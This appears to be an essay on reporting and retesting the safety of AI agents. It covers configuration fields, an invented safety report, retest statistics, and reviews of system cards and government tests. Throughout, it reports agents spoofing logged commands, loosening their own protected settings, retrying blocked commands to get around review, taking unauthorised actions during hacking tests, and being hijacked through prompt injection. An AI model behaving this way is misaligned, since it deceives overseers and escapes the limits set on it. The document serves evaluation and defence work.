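Whether the scoring rule covers tool calls as well as text can matter even more. Masters and colleagues reanalysed public results from GAP, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents with tools. The agent's written reply was safe in 4,855 runs, but in 1,002 of those (20.6%) the agent also made a forbidden tool call. In 997 of the 1,002, it had visibly refused the request. A score based on the text alone would count all 1,002 runs as safe.

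The largest effect in the paper is less convincing. The same entries to a set of machine-learning competitions pass 34.2% of the time if passing requires a result above the median and 13.3% if it requires a gold medal, a difference of 20.9 points. The two rules measure different things, and few readers would confuse them if the report named the rule. τ-bench, a test of tool use, provides better evidence, since the choice of grader changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On two simpler tests with single answers, alternative rules changed the score by 1 point or less.

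A Rollout Card includes a "drops manifest", a list of the fields and runs that a score used and those it left out. A short safety report can give most of this information in two lines, one stating the scoring rule and the other stating how many runs were started and how many were scored.

### A one-page safety report

The report below is for the hypothetical coding agent. Every name, version, date and number in it is invented.

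| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in a customer's code, issue tickets or packages |
| Model | Orrin 2, version 2026-08-14, high reasoning effort, no fallback model |
| Harness | Fixwell 4.2.1, released 1 September 2026, with default instructions |
| Tools | Shell, file editor, test runner, package installer |
| Permissions | Reading, editing and testing run automatically; installing a package or merging into the main branch needs approval. In the test, a script approved every installation |
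| Sandbox | Linux container; can write only to the project folder and reach only one package registry |
| Safeguards | Provider's cyber filter on; harness labels outside text as untrusted |
| Budget | 150 steps, 2 million tokens and 45 minutes per run |
| Attack tasks | 200 cases: 80 in code comments, 60 in issue tickets, 60 in package documentation; the attacks don't adapt |
| Runs | Three per case, each from a fresh start; 612 started, 12 crashed and had to be repeated, 600 scored |
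| Scoring | An attack succeeds if a secret leaves the sandbox or a malicious change reaches the developer's approval screen; a program checks the files and network logs |
| Attack success | 36 of 600 runs, or 6.0% (95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%) |
| Cases with at least one success in three runs | 21 of 200, or 10.5% (95% interval 7.0% to 15.5%) |
| Utility | Bug fixed in 205 of 250 ordinary jobs, or 82.0% (95% interval 76.8% to 86.3%), and in 474 of 600 attacked runs, or 79.0% |
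| Unprompted overreach | 0 of 250 ordinary jobs (95% upper limit 1.2%) |
| Changes during runs | The agent rewrote its working notes in 31 runs; no change to tools, permissions or sandbox |
| Tester and records | An outside laboratory, paid by the developer, ran the tests and holds the logs; the configuration's fingerprint begins 7c1e |
| Not tested | Automatic approval of merges; tools and instruction files added by customers; memory kept between jobs; Windows; attackers who adapt |

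The interval for attack success counts each of the 200 cases once, because repeated runs of the same case tend to have the same result. Treating all 600 runs as independent would give an interval of 4.4% to 8.2%, which is too narrow. For an attacker who can plant the same text three times, the 10.5% matters more than the 6.0%.

The utility row shows that the agent still fixes most bugs while under attack, so its low attack success rate doesn't come from giving up. The agent didn't overreach unprompted in any of the 250 jobs, but with so few jobs the true rate could still be about one in 100.

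The 6.0% includes malicious changes that a careful developer might reject on the approval screen. The last row matters more than the result for customers who approve merges automatically, because nobody tested their configuration.

### How complete published descriptions are

Published descriptions of agents usually cover the test much more fully than the agent. In *AGENT-O*, Li and Tao (2026) scored 279 papers on healthcare agents for how completely they reported five topics. Runtime and architecture (the agent's parts, tools, memory and model) was incomplete in 84.6% of the papers to which it applied. Evaluation (datasets, metrics, comparisons and errors) was incomplete in 25.8%.

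The 84.6% figure for incomplete descriptions includes both partial and missing ones, so it sounds worse than it is. Of 260 applicable papers, 40 fully described the runtime and architecture, 188 did so partially and 32 (12.3%) did not describe them at all. The topic also covers so many details that it is easy to describe only in part.

The difference between topics remains under a fairer count that gives half a point for a partial description, as in Li and Tao's overall scores. By that count, the papers average 52% for runtime and architecture and 85% for evaluation.

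GPT-5.1 assigned the labels from text extracted from each paper. Software then checked the quoted evidence and could lower a score but not raise it. No panel of human reviewers settled the labels, so the percentages are estimates, and an error that affects one topic more than another could change the gap. The papers came from the source lists of two earlier reviews, plus one benchmark paper added in advance, so they may not represent the whole field. The scores cover only research papers and don't measure how well companies document products or how safe any agent is.

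Reuel and colleagues found a similar gap in a much larger collection of public test results, mostly from outside healthcare. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing. But their software imports results from leaderboards and shared databases, so it may miss a setting that a developer reported only in a PDF appendix.

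### Trade secrets and help to attackers

A company may have spent months on its prompts and tool descriptions, and a full report would reveal them to competitors. Gertler and colleagues accept that this limits what companies will publish. They propose that companies leave source code and private prompts out of the public version but keep the files so that an authorised auditor can inspect them.

A hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, connects the public version to the private files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash. The company publishes the hash with the test result. An auditor who later receives the prompt can recalculate the hash and confirm that it is the file the company committed to, but a competitor can't recover the prompt from the hash.

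A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the company published the hash, but not that the agent used the file. A hash also doesn't hide a value chosen from a short list, because anyone can hash every option and compare. Claude Code's documentation lists five permission modes, so a competitor could hash all five and see which one matches. The company should hash the whole configuration together with a random value, or publish the mode.

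Tiered access goes further, giving different readers different amounts of detail. Masters and colleagues let a publisher release a full, redacted or access-gated record, a summary, or only a description, provided that the card explains what is missing and why. OpenAI's list is much looser because it applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which would let a developer withhold nearly anything without marking the gap. A marked gap is far better for readers because they can see what to ask for.

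The software bill of materials, a structured list of the components in a piece of software, is a precedent for partial disclosure. US Executive Order 14028 formalised the process, and Gertler and colleagues argue that these lists made software supply chains auditable without full disclosure. The comparison supports publishing names and versions, but it's weaker for settings, which differ between customers of the same release. Disclosure therefore requires both a list for the release and a record from each customer's own system.

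Secrecy can also protect users. An attacker who reads that nobody tested the agent's long-term memory has a good idea where to attack first, and a copy of the filter's rules would help even more. But many basic facts are already public. Claude Code's documentation describes its permission modes and sandboxing software, because customers need this information to set up the product.

This suggests giving each reader only the details they need. The public version can state what the sandbox covers, which actions need approval and which broad settings the tester left out. Buyers and auditors can see exact instructions, tool descriptions and logs under a confidentiality agreement. The developer can share filter rules and working attacks with only a small group of testers, at least until it has fixed the problem. Gertler and colleagues don't measure how much a public description helps attackers,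 so that is a matter of judgment here.

Withholding the description also makes failures harder to investigate. Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which a coding agent in the editor Cursor had access to a database, and text submitted by an ordinary user could take effect with the agent's authority. A published description would have shown which controls were in force, although it wouldn't have prevented the problem.

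### The cost of keeping records

Long forms have not worked well. Reuel and colleagues point out that manual checklists repeat work developers have already done for other documents, and that this kind of documentation is not widely used. They fill their cards automatically from existing sources and accept partial entries. Gertler and colleagues likewise recommend generating the description from the agent's configuration, because a separately maintained document soon goes out of date.

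A program can copy the model version, tool list, permissions and sandbox settings into the one-page report, but a person still has to state the claim, choose the tasks and work out which settings the test left out. Software that extracts details from publications can't find details that nobody published. Reuel and colleagues reported a median completeness score of 10.7% across 635 benchmarks.

Keeping the run logs may save money later. Masters and colleagues computed the GAP result from released files, with no new agent runs. Without those files, anyone with the same question would have had to rebuild the setup and pay for new runs, and the provider might have withdrawn the model by then.

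### Records written by the system they describe

An agent that can turn off an approval step may also be able to leave that change out of its log. Agents have already falsified records on a small scale. Gertler and colleagues report that an independent investigation found agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face sharing ways to make the recorded command differ from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such spoofing in places. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators did not establish that any of these attempts worked.

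The basic protection is an append-only log that the agent can't write to directly. In a Rollout Card, undoing a change adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. Numbering the entries makes missing ones visible, and hashes reveal changes to the files.

Protecting a log doesn't help if its entries were wrong when they were written. If the coding agent tells the harness that it ran the tests when it deleted them, a perfectly protected log will preserve the false entry. Gertler and colleagues therefore want changes recorded where they take effect, then compared with a separate observation of the system. For the coding agent, the sandbox can log which programs ran and which files changed, and a checker outside the sandbox can compare those logs with the agent's account. The report should also name any part that nobody could observe.

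The developer may be able to alter a log that the agent can't, which is a separate problem because the developer has a commercial interest in the result. In the invented report, the outside laboratory holds the logs. This is more secure than a hash of files on the developer's own server, though the developer's payment to the laboratory is still worth disclosing.

### The smallest common set of fields

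The six formats describe different things, and no field appears in the same form in all of them. Seven fields appear in at least three.

| Field | Formats that include it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI, Rollout Cards, Evaluation Cards |
| Harness and its configuration | Harness Card, HarnessCard, Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI, Evaluation Cards |
| Tools | Harness Card, Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI |
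| Permissions and sandbox | Harness Card, HarnessCard, Gertler and colleagues |
| Budget or run limits | Harness Card, Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI, Evaluation Cards |
| Tasks and scoring rule | OpenAI, Rollout Cards, Evaluation Cards |
| Logs, and where they come from | Harness Card, Gertler and colleagues, Rollout Cards |

These seven items are a sensible minimum for any published agent score. A developer already knows all of them by the time a test ends and can publish most of them without revealing a prompt.

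These fields aren't enough for a safety claim. With only these fields, the invented report would lose its interval, its count of crashed runs and its list of untested settings, so a customer who uses automatic approval could easily assume the 6.0% applies to their own setup. A safety report should also give the number of runs started and scored, an interval around the result, the provider's and harness's safeguards, and the untested settings. If the agent can change its own tools, instructions or permissions, the report also needs a record of changes during the runs, though only two of the six formats include one.

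## When a changed configuration needs a new test

A safety report covers one configuration, but the company with the coding agent sells many. Suppose it offers 5 models, 3 harness versions, 4 permission modes, 2 sandbox settings and 10 sets of tools. That makes 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 1,200 configurations. At 384 runs each, as in HarnessRisk, testing all of them would take 460,800 runs.

If a run takes ten minutes and the company can do 100 runs at once, the testing takes 32 days. One new model version during that time adds another 240 configurations. The count also leaves out instruction files, which customers can write in endless ways. Configurations may be too numerous and too short-lived to test.

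This objection is more serious the more the settings interact. If they did not interact, the company could test one baseline, change one setting at a time, and calculate the remaining results by addition. It would need to test only 20 configurations, which would take about 13 hours, and could calculate the other 1,180. But on the HarnessRisk grid, where only the model and the harness varied, their interaction accounted for 15.5% of the variance. A company that tests only some of the configurations is therefore assuming that certain interactions are small.

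Researchers have written little about how long a test result stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 were mainly about validity over time. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who did not settle what evidence justifies recertifying an agent after an update or a new tool.

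### Which changes are material

Gertler and colleagues define a material change as any change to the model or harness. This definition works well for deciding what to log, because a program can apply it without judging the risk. It is too broad for deciding what to retest, since correcting a typo in the system prompt would trigger hundreds of runs. For retesting, the company also has to ask whether the change could make an earlier result wrong, and which claim that would affect.

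| Change | Part affected | Where the company could see it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider silently updates the model | Model | The exact version identifier, if the provider changes it; otherwise only the agent's behaviour | Every claim that depends on the model's choices |
| A developer rewords the system prompt | Operational knowledge | A comparison of the two texts | Overreach and hidden instructions, using requests in several wordings |
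| A customer adds a connector | Tools | The tool list | Attacks that arrive through the connector and leaks that leave through it |
| A tool's owner alters it after vetting | Tools | A hash of its description, or nowhere if only the code on the owner's server changed | Every claim that involves the tool |
| A user switches off approvals | Permissions | The settings, checked against logged permission events | Every claim that relied on approval |
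| The agent edits its own instructions or tests | Operational knowledge or verification | A comparison of the files, made from outside the sandbox | Overreach, and whether finished work really passes |

*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends retesting every prompt after a model change, because a different model may interpret the same instructions differently. The guide also recommends treating every change to a prompt like a change to code.

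Rewording an instruction can move a failure instead of fixing it. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied Dispach, a harness that gives agents a tool for changing their own settings. They tried two ways of telling the agent not to loosen six protected settings. These are the runs, out of 36, in which GPT-5.6 Luna changed a protected setting anyway.

| Instruction | User named the setting | User described only a goal |
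|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | 17 | 8 |
| Prohibition naming the six settings | 0 | 10 |
| Prohibition describing the forbidden effects | 19 | 0 |

A developer who replaced one prohibition with the other and retested with only one kind of request could see a perfect score and miss the new failure. With only six different requests of each kind, the exact counts could easily change, but the pattern is clear.

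An altered tool is harder to catch because its name and the customer's settings can look exactly as they did on the day of the test. Gertler and colleagues describe the "rug-pull" attack, in which a vetted tool changes but is still trusted.

Even the settings page may not match what the harness does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports a case in which the user had set Claude to ask before creating an email draft, but the logged request indicated that no approval was required. This is a single case, but it's a good reason to check the harness's behavior as well as its settings page.

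It is less clear how the definition applies when a coding agent edits tests. The tests in a customer's codebase belong to the environment, but they also serve as the harness's verification component if the harness uses them to decide whether a job is finished. In that case, an agent that weakens the tests has changed how the harness checks its work.

### Agents that change their own limits

Hossain and Mahmud found that, when not prohibited from doing so, Luna loosened one of its own limits on 25 of 72 requests. In 17 of the 25, the user had asked for that change by name, and every request allowed the agent to change its settings. The other eight are more worrying because the user wanted an ordinary result, and loosening a limit was the shortest way to get it. The changes took effect the next time the agent started, so an agent could run with wider limits than it had when it was tested.

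A check at the point of saving worked much better than instructions. It refused any forbidden change to a protected setting, whatever the model had decided. The two models attempted such a change in 65 of 167 runs, and none got through. The number of attempts needs reporting too, because the count of successful changes would also be zero if the models had never attempted one.

The check covers only the tool for changing settings, so an agent with a shell can bypass it by editing the settings file directly. Our coding agent has a shell, so the company would have to keep the protected settings outside the agent's sandbox.

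A series of permitted edits can also add up to a loss of oversight. For example, an agent might weaken a test and later remove an approval step. Gertler and colleagues call this "progressive envelope degradation". A reviewer who compares each new configuration only with the previous one may accept every edit.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking the whole chain of steps that made a later action possible. It separates permission to store something from permission to let it influence a later action. For example, the coding agent may be allowed to save a note that a certain package source is reliable, but the note shouldn't count as approval for a later job to install from that source.

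Ordinary releases can drift in the same way. Suppose the company accepts a new harness version if attack success rises by no more than 2 percentage points over the previous version. If the rate starts at 6%, five releases could each add 2 points and pass, bringing the rate to 16%. If the company also compared each release with the original under the same limit, it would reject the second release.

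### Testing fewer configurations

The company could certify a range of settings, such as any time limit from 15 to 45 minutes with any of the ten tool sets, and test a few combinations within it. This assumes that nothing in the range is much worse than the tested combinations. That is reasonable for a time limit, where the tester can try both ends, but tool sets have no order, so there are no ends to test. A tool that reads passwords and one that posts to a public website may each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

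Testing every pair of settings at least once protects against failures that need two particular settings at once. For our 1,200 configurations, 50 well-chosen ones contain every pair, which cuts the total to 19,200 runs. The company could still miss a failure that needs three.

Testers could instead run fewer tests by covering only the riskiest configuration in the range, with approvals off, the looser sandbox and every tool connected. If the agent passes, it should also pass in stricter configurations. This holds only if loosening a setting never makes the agent safer and the same configuration is the riskiest for every model. In HarnessRisk, OpenClaw had the highest average attack success rate, so a tester would probably have chosen it as the riskiest harness. It was the riskiest for three of the four models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 11.4 points higher in Hermes than in OpenClaw.

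Individual restrictions are more predictable than whole harnesses, but a stricter rule can still backfire. If the harness refuses a command and lets the agent try again, the agent may take a route that nobody tested. Ending the run avoids this but may leave the job unfinished.

Retesting only on named triggers, such as the six changes in the table above, assumes that someone notices when a trigger occurs and that every other change is harmless. But the same change can be harmless with one model and not with another. Hossain and Mahmud found a bug in Dispach that put the user's message after the actions the agent had taken in response to it. In 23 of 36 replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 said that the change the user requested had been made before the request. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 4 of 36, and Luna never mentioned the order. A company that introduced such a bug in a minor release and checked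 the release only with Luna would probably miss the bug.

When the model and the prompt both need to change, *AI Assurance* recommends testing the new model with the old prompts first, then adding the new prompts. This makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. The final combination still needs its own test, because a prompt that helps one model may do nothing for another, as OpenAI's confirmation policy showed with Sol and Astra.

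Sampling by use concentrates testing on the configurations customers use most. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 configurations handle 90% of all jobs, and attacks on those 60 succeed 6% of the time. That rate is a fair summary of the whole set only if the other 1,140 are about as safe. If a bad combination of model and harness pushed their rate to 50%, the average over all jobs would be 10.4%, and almost half of that would come from untested configurations. An attacker who can choose a target would also look for those configurations.

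Monitoring after release covers whatever customers run, including combinations the company didn't anticipate. But it works only if harm is visible in the logs, and some customers may be harmed before the company learns of the problem. It is also slow to reveal problems in rarely used configurations. If one job in a thousand contains an attack, a configuration that handles 50 jobs a week will receive two or three attacks a year. A monitor that works with one harness can also fail with another, as the provider's filter seems to have done in Lasso's comparison.

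### What old logs can settle

Logs can also help the company assess a change before making it. The method in Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, takes each logged job and finds the first point at which the changed system would act differently. There are three possibilities:

- The changed system would have done the same throughout, so the old outcome stands.
- A new rule would have ended the job. The log shows what happened up to that point, and the company states how it counts a stopped job, for instance as a failure with no further harm.
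- The job would have continued differently. The log doesn't contain what comes next, so the company has to find similar logged cases, calculate the best and worst possible outcomes, or restore a saved copy of the sandbox and run the rest.

Suppose a monitor scored the risk of four commands in one job as 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. Under a new rule that ends a job at any score above 0.94, this job would have ended at the third command. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the job, nobody can tell whether the rule would have prevented it. In the paper's experiments, the highest harm rate that the data couldn't rule out rose by up to 2.5 times when the timing of harm was left out.

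Zhao and colleagues also tested two rules that refuse a risky command and let the agent try again. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 jobs whether either rule was acceptable. When they reran only the jobs in which the rule would have refused a command, they reached the same decisions as with live tests and made half as many calls to the agent. However, they chose the size of the live test for this comparison afterwards and ran everything in one kind of sandbox, so the reduction in calls could be quite different for a commercial product.

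The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent has no information about the new rule. An unannounced model update violates the first assumption, and stating the rule in the system prompt violates the second. The method works best for testing stricter permissions. It works less well for a new connector, because the company has no relevant logs, or for a new model, which may act differently from the old one at the first step. Reruns do capture how the model and the new rule interact, because they use the two together.

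### How large a change a retest can detect

Suppose the company retests one configuration and half of the attacks succeed. With 384 independent runs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 384), or about 5 percentage points either way. With 128 independent cases, it is about 8.7 percentage points.

HarnessRisk's 384 runs are 128 cases repeated three times, so the right margin lies somewhere between the two. Because runs of the same case tend to agree, the second and third add less information than new cases would. The number of independent runs that the data are worth is

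effective runs = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of cases, m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. If ρ is 0, the 384 runs count in full. If ρ is 1, the repeats add nothing and the total is worth 128. At 0.5 it is worth 192, with a margin of about 7 points. Hossain and Mahmud judged that their 36 runs of six requests were worth "nearer six than 36".

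A retest usually has to compare two versions, which takes more data than estimating one rate. These are the approximate numbers of independent cases per version needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Attack success before | Attack success after | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6% | 54.7% | 25 |
| 6% | 12% | 360 |
| 6% | 9% | 1,200 |

The top row shows the gap between GLM-5.2 in Nanobot and in OpenClaw. The company could run a 25-case check every night and would probably notice a collapse of that size, including one caused by a silent model update. That check would usually miss a doubling from 6% to 12%, so it can't replace a full test after a trigger. Using the same cases for both versions normally reduces the numbers somewhat.

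Testing many configurations also produces false alarms. If the company compared all 1,200 with their previous versions and nothing had changed, about 60 would still look different at the 5% level. The company should repeat those tests with new cases before blocking a release.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem when they want to keep improving software that a regulator has approved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, which lets the maker carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one. Congress authorized these plans by law in December 2022.

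FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. The current version, from August 2025, recommends the same three. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some changes still require a new submission. FDA has also drafted a similar policy for medical devices in general.

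The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker sets the pass criteria in advance. It compares each modified device with both the original and the latest version to guard against the slow drift described earlier. If a change fails its criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the change doesn't go ahead.

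The guidance gives hypothetical examples of where the line falls.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | A new claim that the monitor predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
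| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the plan listed the change, but the maker couldn't follow the agreed test, so the approval no longer covered the change. A company that replaced its coding agent's model under a plan but also switched to a more lenient grader would be in the same position.

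A plan for the coding agent might allow new versions of the same model and harness without fresh approval if the upper 95% limit for attack success stays below 12% on 200 new cases. It could require approval for a connector to customers' email, because that adds a new kind of input, as the heat-sensing camera did. Automatic merging would also need approval, because it removes the developer who checks the agent's work, much as the patients' version removes the doctor.

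FDA's approach can also cover changes that differ between sites and updates that software makes automatically. FDA suggests setting boundaries for automatic updates and considers such updates case by case. An agent that rewrites its own notes could fit this approach if something outside the agent's control enforced the boundaries.

The comparison is weaker when other people control parts of the product. A device maker usually decides when to retrain its model, but the coding agent's model provider may update the model without asking. Customers can also connect tools that didn't exist when the company wrote its plan. The company can require notice of model updates in its contract with the provider. For an unknown tool, the plan would have to block the connection or state that the old test results don't apply until someone tests the agent with that tool.

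## What developers and evaluators report now

Most public evidence about the safety of AI agents comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models (Google and xAI call them model cards). One card can contain results from many configurations, some or all of which customers may be unable to use.

### Test conditions in system cards

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI is fairly open about which protections were missing from a test. The table lists the conditions the card gives for six agent safety results.

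| Test | Harness and tools | Safeguards | Effort or attempts | Do users get this configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (Gray Swan) | Coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios; harness not named | On | Up to 15 attempts | Not stated |
| Reaction to a blocked command | Codex's auto-review step, with gaps in its setup | Off | Maximum reasoning effort | No |
| False reports about coding work | Harness not named | Standard developer prompt removed | Maximum reasoning effort | No |
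| Ambiguous workplace jobs | Email, messaging, browser and sales applications; harness not named | With and without the confirmation policy | Not stated | The policy is the default; the rest isn't stated |
| Replay of past coding tasks | Production Codex harness and prompt; simulated tool replies | Not stated | Not stated | The closest match, though the tasks came from OpenAI's staff |
| Supply-chain attacks (AISI) | An internal version of the testing tool Inspect Petri; simulated tool replies | Not stated | Not stated | No |

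OpenAI often switches safeguards off because a filter could hide the model's bad behaviour. This makes sense for testing the model, but it leaves customers with few results about the product. Only the replay ran in a production harness with its production prompt, and even there another model simulated the tool replies. When a judge model was asked to pick the real run from each pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

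The blocked-command test starts just after auto-review has refused a command. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. Sol exploited the gaps in the auto-review setup in 0.3% of runs. Customers who configure auto-review properly should see fewer successful bypasses, though perhaps as many attempts.

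In the workplace test, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the confirmation policy and 7.4% with it. The card labels the second condition as the default for users, which keeps readers from mistaking the 38.0% for the product's failure rate. Most of the other results have no such label.

Published results can also change after a model's release. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. On the same day, it updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so the card now contains results from both versions. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Customers who want to use dots can't assume that the results in the main part of the card apply to those agents.

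Astra behaves differently for different users even under the same name, because OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, has a chapter on agents, with separate sections on malicious use of Claude Code, malicious computer use, influence campaigns and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an agent reads). In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also compared claude.ai with the API without a system prompt, and found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. This finding is useful to a company like our coding-agent vendor, whose product won't have such instructions unless the company writes them.

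The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If we treat the scenarios as independent, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 2.3%. Anthropic claims this near-immunity for its own software, so another company's browser agent on the same model may not share it.

The Decoder also gives Opus 5's attack success rate in a Gray Swan test, which was 2.0% after 15 attempts, against 8.5% for Astra. These figures would show that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant only if both models faced the same attacks, with comparable harnesses and the same treatment of safeguards. Astra's figure comes from 1,810 attacks chosen from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026, with safeguards on. Buyers should check whether Anthropic's figure has the same basis before they compare the two.

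Developers have started to publish more about prompt injection. The technology news site VentureBeat compared the cards for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, but didn't show how attack success varied between types of agent or rose with repeated attempts. Google reported improvements over earlier models, but didn't give absolute attack success rates. Astra's card now gives attack success rates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, which is a clear improvement.

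Google still organises its model cards by model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for Gemini 4 Argon and one for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but none for the agent products Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the cards are meant to provide essential information on Gemini models, including their safety performance.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has the simplest mismatch between a test and a product. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but xAI discloses that it ran its tests in single-agent mode unless it says otherwise. HarnessAudit found that agents working in a team adhered to limits much less, so xAI's results could easily be too optimistic for customers who use the multi-agent mode.

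### UK tests with safeguards switched off

The UK's AISI published results in 2026 that are easy to misread without knowing how the tests were configured. In one test, agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves success. According to OpenAI, AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI also disabled the model's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying capability. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope.

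In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, Jungco (2026) reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. They included creating fake identities and targeting real developers, though AISI identified no real-world harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17.

One run can contain several unauthorised actions, and a fair comparison also needs the number of runs for each model, so these counts don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as likely as Sol to exceed its instructions. The agents had been told to hack and were running without their usual filters, so customers can't infer from the overall rate, 8% of runs, how often either model misbehaves in a product.

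A later AISI test covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. AISI based it on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. In the simulation, internet access seems to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge have failed. The agent can't reach any real system.

TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports AISI's results from 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

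AISI's rates in OpenAI's card were 12.0% when the instructions didn't mention internet access and 0.4% when they more explicitly ruled it out, so a headline such as "Astra attacks outsiders 29% of the time" would be badly wrong. The 12.0% and 29.2% could differ because of the scenarios, the version of Astra or the definition of an attack, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

The comparison with Sol is also specific to this test. OpenAI's test with tempting targets ran without cyber safeguards too, but the two models ranked in the opposite order there, because Sol often attacked the targets and Astra never did. Each ranking is evidence of how the models respond to a particular temptation, so neither is enough to call one model safer than the other.

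Skill could explain part of Astra's higher rate, since an agent has to be capable of an attack to complete one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easier challenges involving off-the-shelf software and hardware rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. Counting attempted attacks would separate skill from inclination better than counting completed ones.

The simulated user also affects the results. In the AISI runs that OpenAI describes, Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions, and sometimes (27%) went ahead even though it had received only automated messages. A product harness that waits for a person's answer would probably have stopped some of these attacks.

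Results obtained with safeguards off are still useful because they show what the filters would have to catch. They also matter for the developer's own research, where agents may run without production safeguards, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. An accurate summary would be: "In simulated hacking tasks with cyber classifiers off, pre-release Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs."

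### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test a whole agent product, ChatGPT Agent. The agent works in a virtual computer with its own browser and can act on websites where the user has logged in. CAISI used early access to help it understand how the system fitted together, then attacked the released version.

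OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two previously unknown vulnerabilities. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent, usually through something the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time.

Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of CAISI's report.

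A bare-model test could not have found this chain, because it includes no virtual computer to take over, no logged-in session to steal and none of the product software that contained the two vulnerabilities. It might show that the model sometimes follows an attacker's instructions, but not what the attacker would gain. Testers running a conventional security test without the model could have found the vulnerabilities and dismissed them, as CAISI almost did.

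Some of OpenAI's own tests of the product were close to bare-model tests. *ChatGPT agent*, the 2025 system card, compares the product with OpenAI's o3 model on questions about social bias. OpenAI also ran both on StrongReject, which tests whether a system gives unsafe answers to harmful requests. ChatGPT Agent's safe-answer rates ranged from 98.7% to 99.6% across categories, always within 0.4 points of o3's. These scores are relevant to misuse by the product's own user. They would probably have been the same before and after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, since the fixes had nothing to do with refusing harmful requests.

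The success rate of roughly 50% comes from OpenAI's account, which doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI also changed the tested configuration almost immediately, so the rate is weak evidence of how secure ChatGPT Agent is now. The result is useful because it shows what kind of failure a test of the whole product can find.

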